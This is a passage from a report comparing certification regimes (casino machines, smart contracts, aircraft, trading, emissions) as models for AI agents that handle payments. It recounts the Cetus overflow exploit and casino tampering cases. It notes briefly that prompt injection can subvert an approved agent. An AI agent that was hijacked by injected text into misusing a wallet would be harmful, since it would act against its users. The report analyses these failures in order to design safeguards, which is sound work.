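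Even this favourable case has had failures. In the early 1990s, Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, secretly altered the software that the board's inspectors used to check machines. When an inspector tested a machine, the altered software installed a hidden instruction that made the machine pay out after someone inserted coins in a particular sequence. Harris was caught in 1995, after an accomplice used numbers he had predicted to win $100,000 at keno, a lottery-like game, in Atlantic City. The public had to trust the tool that verified the machines, much as a bank that relies on attestation has to trust its verification software.

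In a second case, a casino in St. Louis noticed in 2014 that some older slot machines had paid out far more than they should have, although nobody had altered them. A player had recorded about two dozen spins on his phone and sent them to associates in Russia. They used the recording to work out the current state of the machine's random number generator, a formula whose results look random but follow a fixed sequence. His phone then signalled when to press the button.

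A hash check couldn't have detected this attack, because the approved program was unmodified. The numbers could also pass a test of how often each result occurred and still be predictable to somebody who knew the formula. The approval process had not ruled out this attack. Prompt injection works against an approved agent in much the same way.

### Audited smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer digital money according to fixed rules. Their developers often choose and pay security firms to audit the code, then publish the reports to attract users. Anyone can inspect the transactions, and often the code too, so proving which program ran is much easier than for an agent on a private server.

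In May 2025, an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, although several firms had audited the exchange. The flaw was in the arithmetic that calculated how many tokens users had to deposit in a pool to receive a given claim on it.

The program multiplied a number by 2^64 and had to fit the result into 256 binary digits, so the original number had to be smaller than 2^192. A function was supposed to reject anything larger, but the programmers had mistakenly set its threshold at 2^256 − 2^192, so it let almost every oversized number through. The computer then dropped the digits that didn't fit, as a four-digit shop till would if it displayed $10,003 as $0003.

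The attacker chose numbers that made the program price an enormous claim at a single unit of a token, then bought such claims and withdrew the real tokens other people had deposited. No key had been stolen, and the contract's code ran exactly as written.

The Sui network's operators then refused to process transactions from two of the attacker's accounts, which froze about $160 million. A community vote later approved returning this money to Cetus. Cetus compensated users with the recovered funds, its own reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation. The recovery depended on the operators' willingness to intervene, which users can't rely on with every blockchain.

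The mistake was in a shared library of mathematical functions, not in the exchange's rules. A certificate for such a system should therefore name the libraries that auditors examined. Naming them could also matter for the purchasing agent, because the software in front of its wallet might use somebody else's code to add up the monthly total.

The correct specification was that the function had to reject every number of 2^192 or more, and software could have checked a formal proof that it did. Such proofs are practical for small, critical functions. Cetus could also have limited how much anyone could withdraw in an hour, which would have reduced the loss even though the reviewers had missed the flaw. A cap on the outcome could have protected Knight in the same way.

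### Comparing the regimes

These cases can't show how often certification fails, because investigators write reports on disasters, not on faulty designs that an examiner rejected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that in the five years before its report, airliners had on average one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Certification probably helped keep that rate low, although pilot training, maintenance and better technology also contributed. Smart contracts have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a bug that an auditor finds before launch rarely makes the news.

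The reports were also written with hindsight. The SEC observes that a simple second check could have caught Knight's missed server, but a firm has thousands of steps it might check twice. Some of the documents also came out of legal negotiations. Knight agreed to the SEC's order without admitting or denying most of the findings, and the Volkswagen statement was part of a plea agreement.

With those limits in mind, the table compares the regimes on four features that seem to have mattered in these cases.

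| Regime | Measurable standard | Fixed product | Checks in real use | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Yes, grams of pollutant per kilometre | Mostly, but software updates can change it | Few before 2015; more since, especially in the EU | Large fines and loss of the right to sell |
| Aircraft | Partly; rules may miss interactions between systems | Fixed between approved changes | Accident investigations and safety orders | Manufacturer can face lawsuits, fines and a grounding |
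| Automated trading | Yes for order and capital limits; less so for behaviour | No, firms often change the code | Automatic checks before each order | Firm bears its own losses and can face fines |
| Casino machines | Yes, a payout table and tests of randomness | Yes, one approved version | Hash checks and records of takings | Maker and casino can lose their licences |
| Smart contracts | Sometimes, if developers write a formal specification | Often, though some can be updated | Public transactions, but usually no one to stop them | Often unclear; auditors usually disclaim guarantees |

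Volkswagen had to meet a measurable standard, but the test measured the wrong conditions. Liability did not prevent the failure at Knight, which lost far more than any control would have cost. Casino approval has the most favourable combination, but it depends on a product simple enough to specify completely. Trading rules are the most useful model for an agent's payments because they require a limit that works even when the program fails, without requiring the program to stay the same or anyone to understand its aims. Knight's case shows that somebody has to test whether that limit can stop an order.
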